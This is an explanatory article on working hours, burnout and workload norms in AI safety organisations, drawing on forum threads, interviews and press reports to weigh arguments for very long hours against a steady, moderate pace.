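# Work culture in AI safety organisations: long hours, all-nighters and sustainable workloads

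## The organisations, the hours they report and where the pressure comes from

AI safety organisations are non-profits, institutes and company teams whose stated purpose is to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence, and the bodies that fund, house and train the people who do this work. Many of these people think AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future), and a good number expect the danger within years. Some work far more than 40 hours a week, and people disagree about whether they should. Some defend very long hours, others prefer a steady, moderate pace or bursts of effort around deadlines, and some think good management matters more than the number of hours.

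Much of the field grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and staff who write about their hours usually post on its discussion board, the EA Forum. There is no census of working hours in AI safety, only scattered first-hand accounts and forum answers. Studies of people in other demanding jobs can help correct these.

### The employers

Research non-profits are the oldest kind of AI safety organisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, dates from 2000. Most of the others, including Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research, are much younger. They are also small. METR and Apollo, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, had roughly 31 and 19 staff respectively in 2025.

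Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run safety teams, though their main business is building AI. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a contractor's informal notes from an attempt to map the whole field, describes DeepSeek and xAI as having basically no safety teams. Governments also employ people in the field, at the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The field also includes university groups, funders such as Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and career advisers such as 80,000 Hours.

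Besides permanent jobs, the field has many fellowships and residencies, which pay people to do supervised work for a limited time. MATS, a research fellowship, is among the best known. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists such programmes. One recent entry is a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, which lasts between six weeks and six months.

Fellows and staff from many employers often share a building. The best-known shared office is Constellation in Berkeley, where people from many of the main organisations work, and London has a similar hub. Someone at Constellation may eat lunch every day with people from other organisations, so ideas about a normal working week can easily spread between employers.

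### How many people work in the field

The commonly cited estimate of the AI safety workforce is about 1,100 full-time equivalents. It comes from a spreadsheet that one researcher compiled in 2025 to update a 2022 count of about 400. He used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. His estimates came to 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters.

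Readers who knew the organisations said some counts were too low and others too high. A researcher at a Berkeley university centre estimated that it had about 18 technical staff, while the spreadsheet listed 10. A Cambridge researcher said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for his centre worked on the relevant risks. Another reader thought the entries for company teams, 40 technical staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, were too low. The 1,100 figure is best read as an estimate of how many people work at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It excludes academics and engineers who do similar work under another name.

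A formal report expected later in 2026 may give a better count. MATS commissioned the mapping project that spring, and the contractor expected MATS to publish the results. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* show why counting staff is hard. One person was listed in senior positions at four organisations because he had taken advisory roles at organisations he funded. One training charity spends perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort on AI. The contractor who did the mapping was not included in any organisation's headcount.

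The field is small, even after any plausible correction to the headcount. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people in the AI industry who focus on making the technology safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. People in the field know roughly how few they are, and this adds to the pressure to work long hours.

### Clocked hours and focused hours

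Two people who both report a 50-hour week may mean different things. One may be counting clocked hours, which include all time at work, even breaks, chat and email, while the other counts only focused hours, which exclude breaks and distractions. Many people in the field use time-tracking software, so they know both numbers at least roughly.

Niel Bowerman, then an AI policy specialist at 80,000 Hours, said in an interview about his habits that he spent 45 to 60 hours a week in the office. Meals, conversations and trips to the bathroom took up 15 to 25% of that time, and his software recorded 35 to 40 hours. Meetings and email took up much of the rest, leaving about 22 hours for the tasks he had named as his priorities. He tried to raise that figure because he thought it would be easier to change than his total hours.

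Most of the other figures come from two threads on the EA Forum. In *How much do you (actually) work?*, Siebe (2021) asked people how many hours they could sustain, excluding breaks and distractions. In *How many hours is your standard workweek?*, Rockwell (2022) asked how long people normally worked each week and why. The table shows some of the answers alongside Bowerman's figures and those of Longview's chief operating officer.

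| Person | Clocked hours a week | Focused or tracked hours a week | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief operating officer, Longview Philanthropy | 48 on average, holidays excluded | not given | own account, 2025 |
| Niel Bowerman, 80,000 Hours | 45–60 | 35–40, meetings and email included | interview |
| Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure | about 70 | about 40, or close to 60 with meetings | Siebe |
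| Buck Shlegeris, safety researcher and manager | not given | about 47 | Siebe |
| "JoshYou" | about 45 | 25–35 | Rockwell |
| "calebp" | about 75, short breaks included | not given | Rockwell |
| "simeon_c" | about 84 | 50–60, calls excluded | Rockwell |
| Jay Bailey, retraining for AI alignment research | not given | about 20 | Rockwell |

Habryka's total depends heavily on the definition used. On the strict count, his 70 hours in the office fell to about 40, which looks similar to Bowerman's total. But Bowerman's tracked hours include meetings, and counted that way, Habryka worked perhaps 20 hours a week more than Bowerman. The same problem affects any comparison of two organisations by their headline hours.

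Shlegeris also gave figures for several periods of his own life. At MIRI he typically worked about 37 hours a week, but for around a third of 2019, when he had bad fatigue, he worked about 20. By May 2021 he was working 47. He attributed the rise to work that felt more tractable, a more senior role and a larger share of management, which tired him less than research. The hours he could sustain had more than doubled in two years, apparently without any change in how much he cared about the problem.

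Longview's chief operating officer said it took some effort to keep her work to 48 hours a week. Her colleagues supported work-life balance, but it was up to her to refuse requests, push back deadlines and drop work that could wait. She had almost never finished her to-do list by the end of the day. Some other leaders at Longview worked more, and some had worked less.

### Why self-reports mislead

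Nobody in the table named a government institute or a large AI company as their employer, so two of the main kinds of employer are missing. Several respondents in the threads did not work on AI. Respondents chose to answer, and they did so in public, under names that colleagues could often recognise. One reader of Siebe's thread expected this to raise the reported hours because people with short weeks would keep quiet, while another thought it might lower them because people with long weeks would not want to brag. A respondent to Rockwell described a moment of alarm after posting, on realising that a future employer might read the comment and take them for a slacker. People in both threads asked for an anonymous form instead.

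People also miscount their hours. When "calebp" first tracked his time, he found that he worked about 35% less than he would have guessed. He said his 75 hours already allowed for this, but Habryka doubted it. Habryka had tracked his own time closely and had managed 10 to 15 people, and in his experience almost nobody works that much for months on end. He offered to bet that a full breakdown of the schedule would show at least 20% fewer hours.

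Research on other workers supports Habryka's general point, though it cannot settle the particular bet. In a 2011 study, researchers for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compared the weekly hours people claimed with diaries of how they spent their time. Slashdot's *People Who Claim To Work 75-Hour Weeks*, which relays the study through a magazine article, reports that claims of 75 hours usually corresponded to about 50 in the diaries. The magazine article concluded that people who claim more than 60 hours are not telling the truth, but the gap does not show that they are lying, since most of them may be remembering their worst week. *I Still Don't Think That You Work 80 Hours Per Week*, on the recruiting trade site ERE, puts the overstatement at about ten hours among people who claim 55 to 64.

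Time logs show a similar pattern. *Extreme jobs and how many hours we work* (Vanderkam, 2021) describes logs from mothers who earned more than $100,000 a year, many of them in consulting, finance, law and technology. The longest week anyone recorded was 69 hours, by an accountant in her busy season, and she generally logged fewer hours during the rest of the year.

If AI safety staff overestimate their hours as other professionals do, a reported 60-hour week is probably closer to 50. Reports of 80 hours are doubtful unless a time log supports them. Bowerman, Habryka and Shlegeris all tracked their time for at least some periods, so their totals of roughly 35 to 47 hours are more reliable, and those weeks are full but not extreme.

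### What counts as burnout

The World Health Organization has an entry for burnout in ICD-11, the current edition of its International Classification of Diseases. The entry describes a syndrome that results from chronic stress at work which has gone without successful management, and it gives three dimensions:

- exhaustion, or a feeling that one's energy has run out;
- growing mental distance from the job, or negative and cynical feelings about it;
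- a sense of being ineffective and of accomplishing little.

The WHO's three dimensions of burnout follow the work of the psychologist Christina Maslach, who published the standard burnout questionnaire with Susan Jackson in 1981. Maslach's terms are exhaustion, cynicism and inefficacy. She originally called cynicism "depersonalisation" because she began by studying nurses, social workers and others who care for people. The WHO classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and uses the word only for stress at work.

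A person who is worn out after a hard month but still likes the job and does it well has only one of the three dimensions of burnout. Surveys in this field rarely distinguish this kind of exhaustion from burnout. In a recent survey, 59% of about 80 people in AI safety and other high-impact causes reported burnout, which may have meant anything from a few tired months to a collapse. The definition of burnout doesn't mention working hours. Long weeks are one of several sources of chronic stress, and someone can burn out working 40 hours a week.

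### From a mission to a long week

The belief that AI is dangerous can lead people to work late, but only through several intermediate steps. The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others.

The need for AI safety work has no natural end point, unlike an accountant's busy season, which ends when the returns are in. The expected benefit of reducing extinction risk can be large even for people who are unsure about the danger. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) discusses his colleague Jacob Tsimerman, who gave up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after winning a Fields Medal. Tsimerman thinks the problem needs everyone who can help. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million.

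Gowers's calculation can easily be applied to working hours, though he was not writing about them. If the 1,100 people in the 2025 count together achieved that reduction in one year of 2,000 hours each, every hour would be worth more than three expected lives on average. That average can make an evening off look indefensible, but the tenth hour of a day may add far less than the third, or may introduce mistakes that somebody has to find later. People motivated by the average do not always allow for this. The respondent who reported 84 hours said their first reason was that they did not want humanity to die.

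Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some have said openly that they pass over good opportunities because they lack time. A grantmaker always has another application to read, and there is a fair chance that nobody else will read it.

Short timelines weaken the usual reason to rest, which is to protect one's ability to keep working in later years. In this field, a timeline is a person's estimate of how long it will be until AI systems transform the world. MIRI, which is at the pessimistic end of the field, wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that its staff would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Its researchers also expect an unprecedented catastrophe if such AI arrives this decade. A doctor or lawyer who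 rests this year protects thirty more years of work, but someone who expects the decisive period to last three years has much less future work to protect, and may come to see rest as a luxury for people with ordinary careers.

Hard work also brings status, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Rockwell opened the 2022 thread by warning that talk of hours can provoke shame or feel like a competition, and the respondent who feared being labelled a slacker clearly thought that employers judged people by their hours. At 80,000 Hours in Bowerman's time, many staff posted their goals for the day in the team's chat and reported back in the evening. Bowerman also asked for a desk where his boss could see his screen. He liked the arrangement and trusted his boss, but granted that most people would find it insanely stressful. He also said that the team was kind about missed goals. Not everyone admires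 very long weeks. Readers gave the 75-hour answer more disagreement votes than agreement votes, and a respondent who worked 60 to 80 hours said that he would generally never recommend more than 60.

Junior people face a further pressure because they must compete for places repeatedly. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026, about twice the workforce in the 2025 count, and there are not enough permanent posts for all of them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that organisations hire very selectively because they are short of senior researchers who can supervise juniors, and that AI tools were raising the standard a human contributor has to meet. Fellows have a few months to produce something impressive before their next application, so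 they have good reason to work weekends whatever their official hours are. This is an inference from their incentives, since no study has compared fellows' hours with those of permanent staff.

Finally, social life adds to the pressure, because in the San Francisco Bay Area a person can work, live and spend weekends with AI safety people. For some, this means that work never quite stops. But one respondent to Rockwell had deliberately merged his working, social and romantic lives, and believed that this had at least tripled his productivity.

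### A summer at Constellation

A participant in the Generator Residency, who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, published the fullest recent description of these pressures that August. The residency serves people heading for field-building and other work outside research. Larkin lists two new programmes that came out of it, a fellowship for senior security professionals and a course for technical people moving into policy.

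The participant saw a fair amount of burnout among the residents. Some felt isolated, and others had periods when the rest of their lives was clearly going badly. One resident arrived with good connections in AI safety and was fairly sure about making a major life change to work in it. This person burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of the safety work they had been doing before the residency.

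Workload alone did not seem to explain it. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and Berkeley made that harder. People talked about AI safety over lunch, the housemates worked on AI, and the subject came up again at an evening event. Someone living like this might work 45 hours a week and still rarely stop thinking about AI safety.

A senior programme manager who knew people across the field told the participant that burnout can be high even among those who do not work the longest hours, because the moral stakes always give them another reason to carry on and make stepping away feel hard to justify. Age may add to this, since many people enter the field before they have learned how hard they can push themselves or how much of their identity they want to tie to a job. Some student organisers treat their university's AI safety group as full-time work and do the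 minimum to stay enrolled.

This is one participant's view of one summer, and the burned-out resident is a single case told second-hand. The participant acknowledged that Generator and Constellation are unusually intense places and that other high-pressure fields may produce many of the same patterns.

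## The case for very long hours

If nobody in a field ever burned out, some people in it could probably have done more. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher and manager, went further in 2022. Anna Salamon had written on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers post, that she saw burnout more often than was good for work on AI risk. Shlegeris asked her how much burnout would be best, and said it seemed plausible to him, though he was not confident, that there should be a lot.

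### The hiring bar and the value of labour now

Shlegeris thought that some people are just good enough for an organisation to hire if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Such a person can contribute to that organisation only by working the longer hours, perhaps for only a year or two before it becomes clear that they cannot keep it up. He acknowledged that they might burn out and permanently give up work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), but he still thought that trying could be the choice with the highest expected value.

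An employer may turn away someone who would work 35 hours, rather than pay them for fewer hours, because the field is short of supervisors and their time is scarcer than money. A manager who spends five hours a week with each researcher can take on only a few, and will get more done through one who works 60 hours than through one who works 35. That could be true even if each of the extra 25 hours produces less than the ones before it.

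The case for very long hours is much stronger if work done now is worth more than work done later. Shlegeris thought it was, because many more people might want to work on alignment in future, which would make each person's hours matter less. The estimated workforce nearly tripled over the next three years, and there are now more trained fellows than posts, which largely supports his view. Short timelines also favour working more now, because work that arrives after the decisive period is worth little. Whether it makes sense to trade later work for more work now then depends on how fast labour loses its value and how long the person lasts before burning out.

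The hiring bar is the weaker part of the argument. Someone who misses it at one organisation may do useful work at another. Salamon pointed out in a reply that competition for places is fierce, so plenty of people fall just below the bar, and the field gains only the difference between the 60-hour worker and whoever would otherwise have had the place. Another commenter had no objection to working 60 hours but thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job to find out whether one burns out. They suggested trying many jobs on many teams until finding one that a person can do for 60 hours, and noticing along the way which parts of the work give energy and which drain it.

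### Learning, rare success and the habits of top performers

In December 2022 Arjun Panickssery made a broader case on the EA Forum. He wanted people who had never seriously considered working 60 hours a week, instead of 30 or 40, to try it as an experiment. Effective altruists had long discussed how much of their income to give away, and Panickssery thought working hours deserved similar attention because a person's output at work also affects how much good they do. He suggested that hard work could even replace frugality as a sign of commitment, now that the movement was less short of money.

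Panickssery's most persuasive argument is that people who work longer learn faster. They finish more projects and try more ways of doing them, which makes each later hour worth more. He thought this mattered most early in a career, and that it could hold even if long hours did not raise a person's immediate output, or lowered it. A new grantmaker who gets through three funding rounds while a colleague gets through two may be noticeably better at judging the fourth, even though they will not have made 50% more good grants.

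This argument is in tension with Shlegeris's. The benefits of learning build up over many years, so they matter most to someone who expects a long career and has a lot to lose from burning out in the third year. Steeply discounting future labour makes burnout matter less, but it also makes the skills someone would have in 2035 nearly worthless. It is therefore hard for one person to rely fully on both the argument from urgency, which suits three-year timelines, and the argument from learning, which suits twenty-year timelines.

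Panickssery also argued that people worry too much about burnout if most of their expected impact comes from a small chance of becoming exceptionally good. He suggested that someone at the 99th percentile might be 100 or more times as valuable as someone at the 90th. Suppose, to simplify, that a top performer is worth 100 ordinary workers, and that long hours would raise a worker's chance of becoming one from 1% to 2%. The extra percentage point is worth about as much as an ordinary career. If everyone who missed the top burned out and produced nothing, long hours would still roughly break even.

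The calculation depends entirely on the assumption that long hours double the chance of success. If the chance stays at 1%, the burnouts are a pure loss. Panickssery's evidence that long hours help came from the habits of successful people. He cited findings that chief executives often work more than 50 hours a week, the long-hours culture of Silicon Valley, and collections of anecdotes about the routines of writers and artists. He thought most of the research on hours and output was poor, and trusted the anecdotes more.

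The collections suffer from survivorship bias because they leave out everyone who kept the same hours and failed. Panickssery replied that the bias matters less if rare success is what counts, because then we want to know what successful people did. This doesn't really answer the objection, because someone deciding whether to work long hours needs to know how many of the people who do so succeed, and a list of successful people can't show that. If nearly all ambitious people work 60 hours a week, nearly all the successful ones will have done so too, whether or not it helped.

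He quoted two managers. The chief operating officer of the satellite company Spire Global said that her company had gone all in on working harder and faster than anyone else. The other manager was Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours, whose example is also less extreme than it looks, because his tracked week was fairly ordinary once breaks are excluded.

Panickssery conceded that the case is weaker for research. He quoted the investor Paul Graham, who could work all the time when running a start-up but only about five hours a day on the harder kinds of writing and programming. The philosopher Will MacAskill guessed that the first three hours of an eight-hour day might produce two-thirds of its value, which would make each of those hours worth, on average, more than three times as much as a later one. He doubted that working ten hours instead of eight added anything in the long run. Holden Karnofsky,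 a grantmaker, thought that working harder could often raise a person's output by 25% at most, and that multiplying it by five or ten required getting better at deciding what to skip.

Panickssery concluded that the experiment would be less worthwhile for researchers and more informative for people in operations, entrepreneurship and community-building. This is a large concession in AI safety, because more than half of the people in the 2025 count worked at technical organisations. The case is therefore strongest for people who run organisations, and for some of the engineering and administrative work that research needs. He also granted that nobody can work three times a normal week, so hours may matter much less than the choice of problem.

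He suggested that readers consider stimulants such as modafinil or Adderall. Commenters warned that these can cause anxiety, that feeling productive is different from producing more, and that seeking a prescription would be a serious mistake for many people.

One commenter said the advice suited people who cared far more about their impact than about time with friends or family, who had comfortably worked about 38 hours a week for at least a couple of years, and who were emotionally stable with no history of depression. Many of the fellows and students who feel the most pressure to work long hours are too young to meet the second condition.

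### Laboratories and people who seem to thrive on it

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and posts on the EA Forum as Dan H, argued in 2023 that many researchers find great returns in working 80 hours a week or more. He was responding to critics of Redwood Research, who had recommended an article on how a sustainable work culture can raise productivity. Hendrycks wrote that this was only part of a spectrum. Some university laboratories set themselves apart by keeping usual hours, he said, but many successful ones work their members hard and it turns out well. He gave the example of Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song's group, whose students found the environment suitable even though they worked so much that it intimidated graduate students elsewhere in the university.

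Hendrycks had done his own PhD at Berkeley, so he could observe Song's laboratory fairly closely. Its members had chosen a demanding laboratory, presumably knowing its reputation. It may do well because of its hours, or because a famous group attracts very able students who would also do well working 50 hours a week. Either way, the example supports letting such laboratories exist more than it supports asking an existing team to work the same way. Hendrycks also wanted the critics to say how much of the discontent at Redwood was about hours and how much was about other things.

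The fullest defence of very long hours for an individual came in the comments on a 2025 LessWrong post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*. The post proposed that the community should reconsider its focus on doom if the danger from AI still feels much the same in 2028 as it did in 2025, partly because people cannot stay frightened for decades without exhausting themselves. A commenter named Ben replied that none of this described him. He had worked about as hard as he knew how since 2015, and would do much the same if his timelines were five years shorter or fifteen years longer. Some of his weeks were 50 hours and some were 70, depending on the work, and he took two to four weeks of holiday a year.

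When another reader urged Ben to take all his holiday, a third commenter defended him. This commenter, who worked closer to 60 hours a week, argued that if someone feels good while working a lot, the default guess should be that more work means more output. Seventy hours a week with two to four weeks off seemed to the commenter a reasonable default for such a person. Seventy hours is about two-thirds of the time left after allowing nine hours a day for sleep and getting ready for it.

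The commenter's main point was that the usual argument for rest is incomplete. Rest may well make people work better, but each hour of it also takes away an hour of work, so the improvement has to be large enough to make up for the loss. Finishing things quickly may also bring extra gains. The reader who favoured holidays accepted this and did the calculation for Ben's case. Going from two weeks off to four means working 48 weeks instead of 50, so the remaining weeks need to be only a little over 4% more productive to make up for the extra fortnight off. Cutting the working week from 70 hours to 40 would require a far larger gain, with every remaining hour producing 75% more.

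The reader also claimed that people become less sharp after 40 hours and that longer weeks backfire after about 12 weeks. The defender was sceptical, having worked such hours for far longer and knowing others who had. But the defender would bet, though not at extreme odds, that a culture emphasising more than about 60 hours a week harms an organisation's productivity, unless the organisation takes special care to hire people who suit that culture. This was partly because organisations often stick to their assumptions despite blatant evidence. In such a culture, an employee who notices that the 65th hour is useless may stay anyway because their colleagues are all still at their desks.

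This is the most defensible version of the view, and it is much narrower than Shlegeris's. It applies only to people who already like working 70 hours a week, and it does not depend on short timelines, as Ben's example shows. Its weakness is that it relies on people to judge their own condition. The reader who favoured holidays said that he had used the same arguments before he burned out.

### Long hours at AI companies

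AI companies are the largest current example of very long working weeks. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI laboratories were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) described new multimillionaires who had no time to spend their money. Several compared their situation to war. One start-up executive joked about a "0-0-2" schedule, from midnight to midnight with a two-hour break at weekends.

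Only a fairly small group at these companies works these hours, according to the article JL reposted in *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results* (2025). Many of them improve the core models or build new capabilities into products, and they often stay after lower-paid colleagues have gone home. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) likewise describes a small set of experts in great demand, some with seven-figure pay.

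Nobody seems to have checked the reported hours against time logs, so they may be as inflated as other professionals' claims about theirs. Corporate card data from the expenses firm Ramp provide some independent evidence of weekend work. They show a surge in Saturday restaurant orders in San Francisco between noon and midnight, far above earlier years and other American cities. Many more people are probably working on Saturdays, though the data can't show whether they work 60 hours a week or 100.

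More recent accounts suggest that the longest hours come in bursts. In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former staff at several companies. According to TechSpot's summary, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI had worked at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025. At the AI start-up they joined next, they worked closer to 50 or 60 hours a week, except before releases.

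How much of this applies to safety staff is unclear, because the Journal gives no separate hours for them and development pushes and releases mainly involve model and product teams. However, its most prominent interviewee was Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who studies what happens inside language models. Batson said he no longer had time for social media and Anthropic's stated concern for ethical AI drove his work ethic. He and his colleagues were trying to improve their understanding of the models faster than the models changed, and he thought they were succeeding.

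Batson's remark adds a premise that Shlegeris and Panickssery did not use. If the people who build models work 90 hours a week, those who study the dangers may fall behind on 40, even if 40 would otherwise be sensible. But there are other ways to keep up besides working longer hours. Aparna Chennapragada, a Microsoft executive, told her staff that AI should work around the clock instead of them. AI agents can now carry out long software tasks, which makes this more practical than when she said it, though employees interviewed by the BBC complained that AI had also given them more work to review.

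### Chosen and required hours

The researchers in the Journal's report repeatedly said they worked long hours by choice, though many felt worn down and missed their friends and families. Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind said she had many good ideas and did not want to leave any unexplored while rivals were making progress. She also said nobody was taking a holiday.

Elsewhere, employers set the expectation. Some start-ups have written weeks of 80 hours or more into their contracts. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, a newsletter for software engineers, names Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent and expects more than 80 hours. Its chief executive said the company tells applicants this, but acknowledged that staff who joined through its acquisition of Windsurf had not signed up for it. In February 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on the Gemini models that 60 hours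 a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity and recommended coming to the office at least every weekday, according to Fortune (2025). Few employees would take a founder's recommendation lightly, even if it is not quite an order. At Meta, some staff had no choice about moving to AI teams, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks*.

Even people who choose to work long hours may feel pressure to do so. Nathan Lambert, who helps to train the open Olmo language models, wrote about his own overwork in Interconnects' *Burning out*. He thought the best researchers work so much because they feel they will otherwise fall behind. There is always another experiment to run or paper to read, and a half-hearted effort now produces a model that nobody uses. Lambert had rowed for a successful university team and found the mindset similar, because 20 hours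 of training a week on top of a degree can feel easy to someone who loves it. But athletes also take rest seriously. As he became more burned out, he got worse at writing and at spotting technical dead ends.

Orosz doubts that compulsory long hours work well even for the companies. He expects more sick leave, lower productivity and more resignations, and points out that such jobs exclude many strong candidates who have children or a long commute. Cognition has an "extreme performance culture", yet its coding agent was among the least-mentioned AI tools in his 2025 survey of engineers. One product's poor showing proves little, but it shows that companies with long hours can also do badly.

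Founders often justify the hours with a belief familiar to safety researchers, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most mental work as well as people, may be months away and that whoever reaches it first will dominate the industry. A job advertisement from the start-up Lovable asked for long hours "with AGI timelines approaching". Orosz does not accept the forecast, and noted that schedules meant to last a few months could easily last for years.

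He thinks money explains much of why staff agree. Few people would work 80 hours a week indefinitely for less than a 40-hour job pays, but most would do it for one to three years if they could leave with $10 million. AI safety non-profits cannot offer that kind of money, so their staff need another reason to accept the same hours. Preventing a catastrophe may be reason enough, but that work has no agreed end date.

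## The case for a steady, moderate pace

An agreed end date matters because people can meet it in ways that leave them worse off later. They can skip sleep and exercise, run up debts or call in favours from friends, and for a while they will get more done. Anna Salamon tried to work out when this makes sense in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), the post that prompted Shlegeris's question about burnout. Salamon helped found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. Like her post, most of the case for a moderate pace consists of argument and personal experience, and nobody has tested it on AI safety staff.

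### Emergencies and maps

Salamon thought that how far a person suspends normal life in an emergency should depend on how long it will last and how well the person knows what would help. Someone with five hours to fix a problem may do well to skip sleep, but someone with a year will probably do better after a normal night. A homeowner who will lose the house without the next mortgage payment can sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because the payment is sure to solve the problem. People without such an accurate "map", as she called it, should usually protect their general abilities, which are more likely to be useful than whatever they would gain by sacrificing them.

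She was unsure how long the AI emergency would last, and would not have been surprised if the greatest danger came within a couple of years or after more than thirty. But she was fairly confident that people understood the problem poorly. She had seen people exhaust themselves in more or less random machine-learning internships because they thought AI risk demanded it. She thought many of those burning out might contribute as much, even within five years, if they instead built up general abilities, such as scientific knowledge, honesty under pressure and practice at finishing projects in groups, along with deep friendships.

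Salamon said her conclusion depended more on the poor maps than on the timescale, so shorter timelines alone aren't enough to reject it. But the maps are better for some jobs than for others. An engineer who has to finish a known set of safety tests before a model is released has a clear task and a close deadline, and by Salamon's principles may reasonably work late. Her argument applies more to the person who decides what the tests should measure.

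She did not object to people pushing their limits on work that excited them, and suggested distinguishing this from harmful borrowing by looking at the rest of their lives. Some people respond to the danger by dropping pointless obligations, exercising and facing awkward conversations. Others live on stimulants in an unpleasant house and say they have no time to read a textbook.

In the comments, Salamon described how putting off having a child had hurt her. She had wanted one around 2016, but decided to wait because of short timelines and what she might contribute. Even a few years later, people she trusted mostly thought the decision had worked, but she fell into what she called a bleached-out depression and found it hard to care about anything. One commenter liked the post but thought many people needed to hear nearly the opposite, that they asked too little of themselves and were less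 fragile than they supposed.

### Salamon's reply to Shlegeris

Salamon granted part of Shlegeris's argument that a few obsessive years could be worth a burnout. She agreed that people working 60 hours a week would probably produce more than the same people at 35 if only one engineering project, such as Redwood's machine-learning experiments, could affect AI safety and each person mattered to it for only a year or two. The workplace with longer hours might also feel saner, because staff who cap their hours in a real emergency may do it by avoiding thinking about how much the work matters. She would still have wanted holidays, because without them she expected people to put a lot of hard work into dumb subtasks.

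She denied that the field was in this situation, partly because people grow more useful with time. In two years, an organisation will want veterans who already know its methods, and most of the engineers in question were young or new to the field. Salamon had once assumed the opposite about herself. In 2009 she thought she needed to work hard for only five years, maybe ten, because after that her part in the effort would be negligible, so it was all right to cut corners. Thirteen years later she thought her part was still not negligible.

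Salamon guessed that a person's growing skill would roughly cancel out the growth of the field, but that guess now looks optimistic. If one person's importance shrinks in proportion to the workforce's growth, someone hired in 2022 had to become almost three times as useful by 2025 to keep up. A novice who learned to supervise others might manage that, but an experienced researcher probably would not. However, the shortage of senior researchers that employers described in 2025 is what one would expect if she was right about veterans. A promising engineer who burned out and left in 2023 might have become one of the supervisors employers now can't find.

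She also saw no single project that mattered more than all the others. Managers were already short of time on some projects, and hiring one fewer marginal recruit would free up some of their time.

Her remaining reason was that the field was still confused and needed people who notice small mismatches between what they are doing and what makes sense, and who will backtrack even if they lose face. She expected more of this from people who average 35 hours a week than from people who average 60, leaving aside short sprints and experiments with one's limits. She thought that working 60-hour weeks over long periods often leads people to give up on important personal goals without realising it, which makes it harder for them to care sincerely about anything. Another commenter doubted that insight had much to do with hours, and cited the mathematician June Huh as an extreme example of someone who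 has many insights without working long days. However, a single exceptional person is weak evidence for either side.

Salamon was also uneasy about treating people as units of labour. Firefighters at a burning building can make ruthless trade-offs and stay clear-headed because they know roughly what their actions will do. She thought that when nobody knows which plan will work, ranking people by their value makes them afraid and less willing to question the plan. A friend of hers complained after a gathering of prominent EAs that everyone seemed to work for one of 30 organisations, each with at most a 0.1% chance of saving the world. Those chances add up to 3% at best, and the friend had heard almost no discussion of the other 97%.

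### Slack and unnoticed ideas

Salamon's point about noticing mistakes drew on the idea of slack, meaning time and energy not committed to any task. *Slack and the Sabbath*, a series of LessWrong essays, uses the word more broadly to mean freedom from binding constraints, which leaves a margin for error.

In *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things*, Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure (writing as Raemon) described changing his mind about what slack is for. He had thought of it mainly as a reserve against surprises and a way to avoid misery. One winter his team took on many difficult projects at once, and he discussed with the alignment researcher John Wentworth whether this was wise. Wentworth told him that the point of slack was to give people space to notice subtle things and think about them.

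Arnold turned this into a rough model in which people do deliberate work, rest or have fun, and notice and mull over things that have no immediate use. When urgent tasks pile up, the noticing stops first. A person who neglects rest eventually gets so tired that they need a week to recover, but nothing comparable happens to a person who stops noticing things. A researcher may spend months making an evaluation run reliably without ever wondering whether it measures the right danger, and nobody will see what was missed.

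In an earlier post, *My slack budget*, Arnold aimed to keep enough slack for three surprise problems a week. He did not consider this selfish and thought the time should come out of a person's long-term budget for improving the world.

A weekly day off is one way to protect time to think. In *Sabbath hard and go home* (2017), Ben Hoffman described a camping trip on which he forgot his spare battery and kept his phone switched off. He soon found he could think about parts of his life that had been too overwhelming the day before, and he wished he had done it years earlier. He realised that if he had kept a Sabbath, he would have had the chance within seven days of noticing a problem.

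Hoffman defined leisure as time when a person is not responding to a constant stream of demands, whether from a boss or a newsfeed. He came to favour something close to the strict Orthodox Sabbath rules, partly because they work as an alarm. Jewish law lets people break the Sabbath to save lives, so someone who has to break it every week should consider whether they are living in a permanent emergency. An AI safety team could use the same test. If its members can't all take one day off in seven, it probably has too few people or too many projects.

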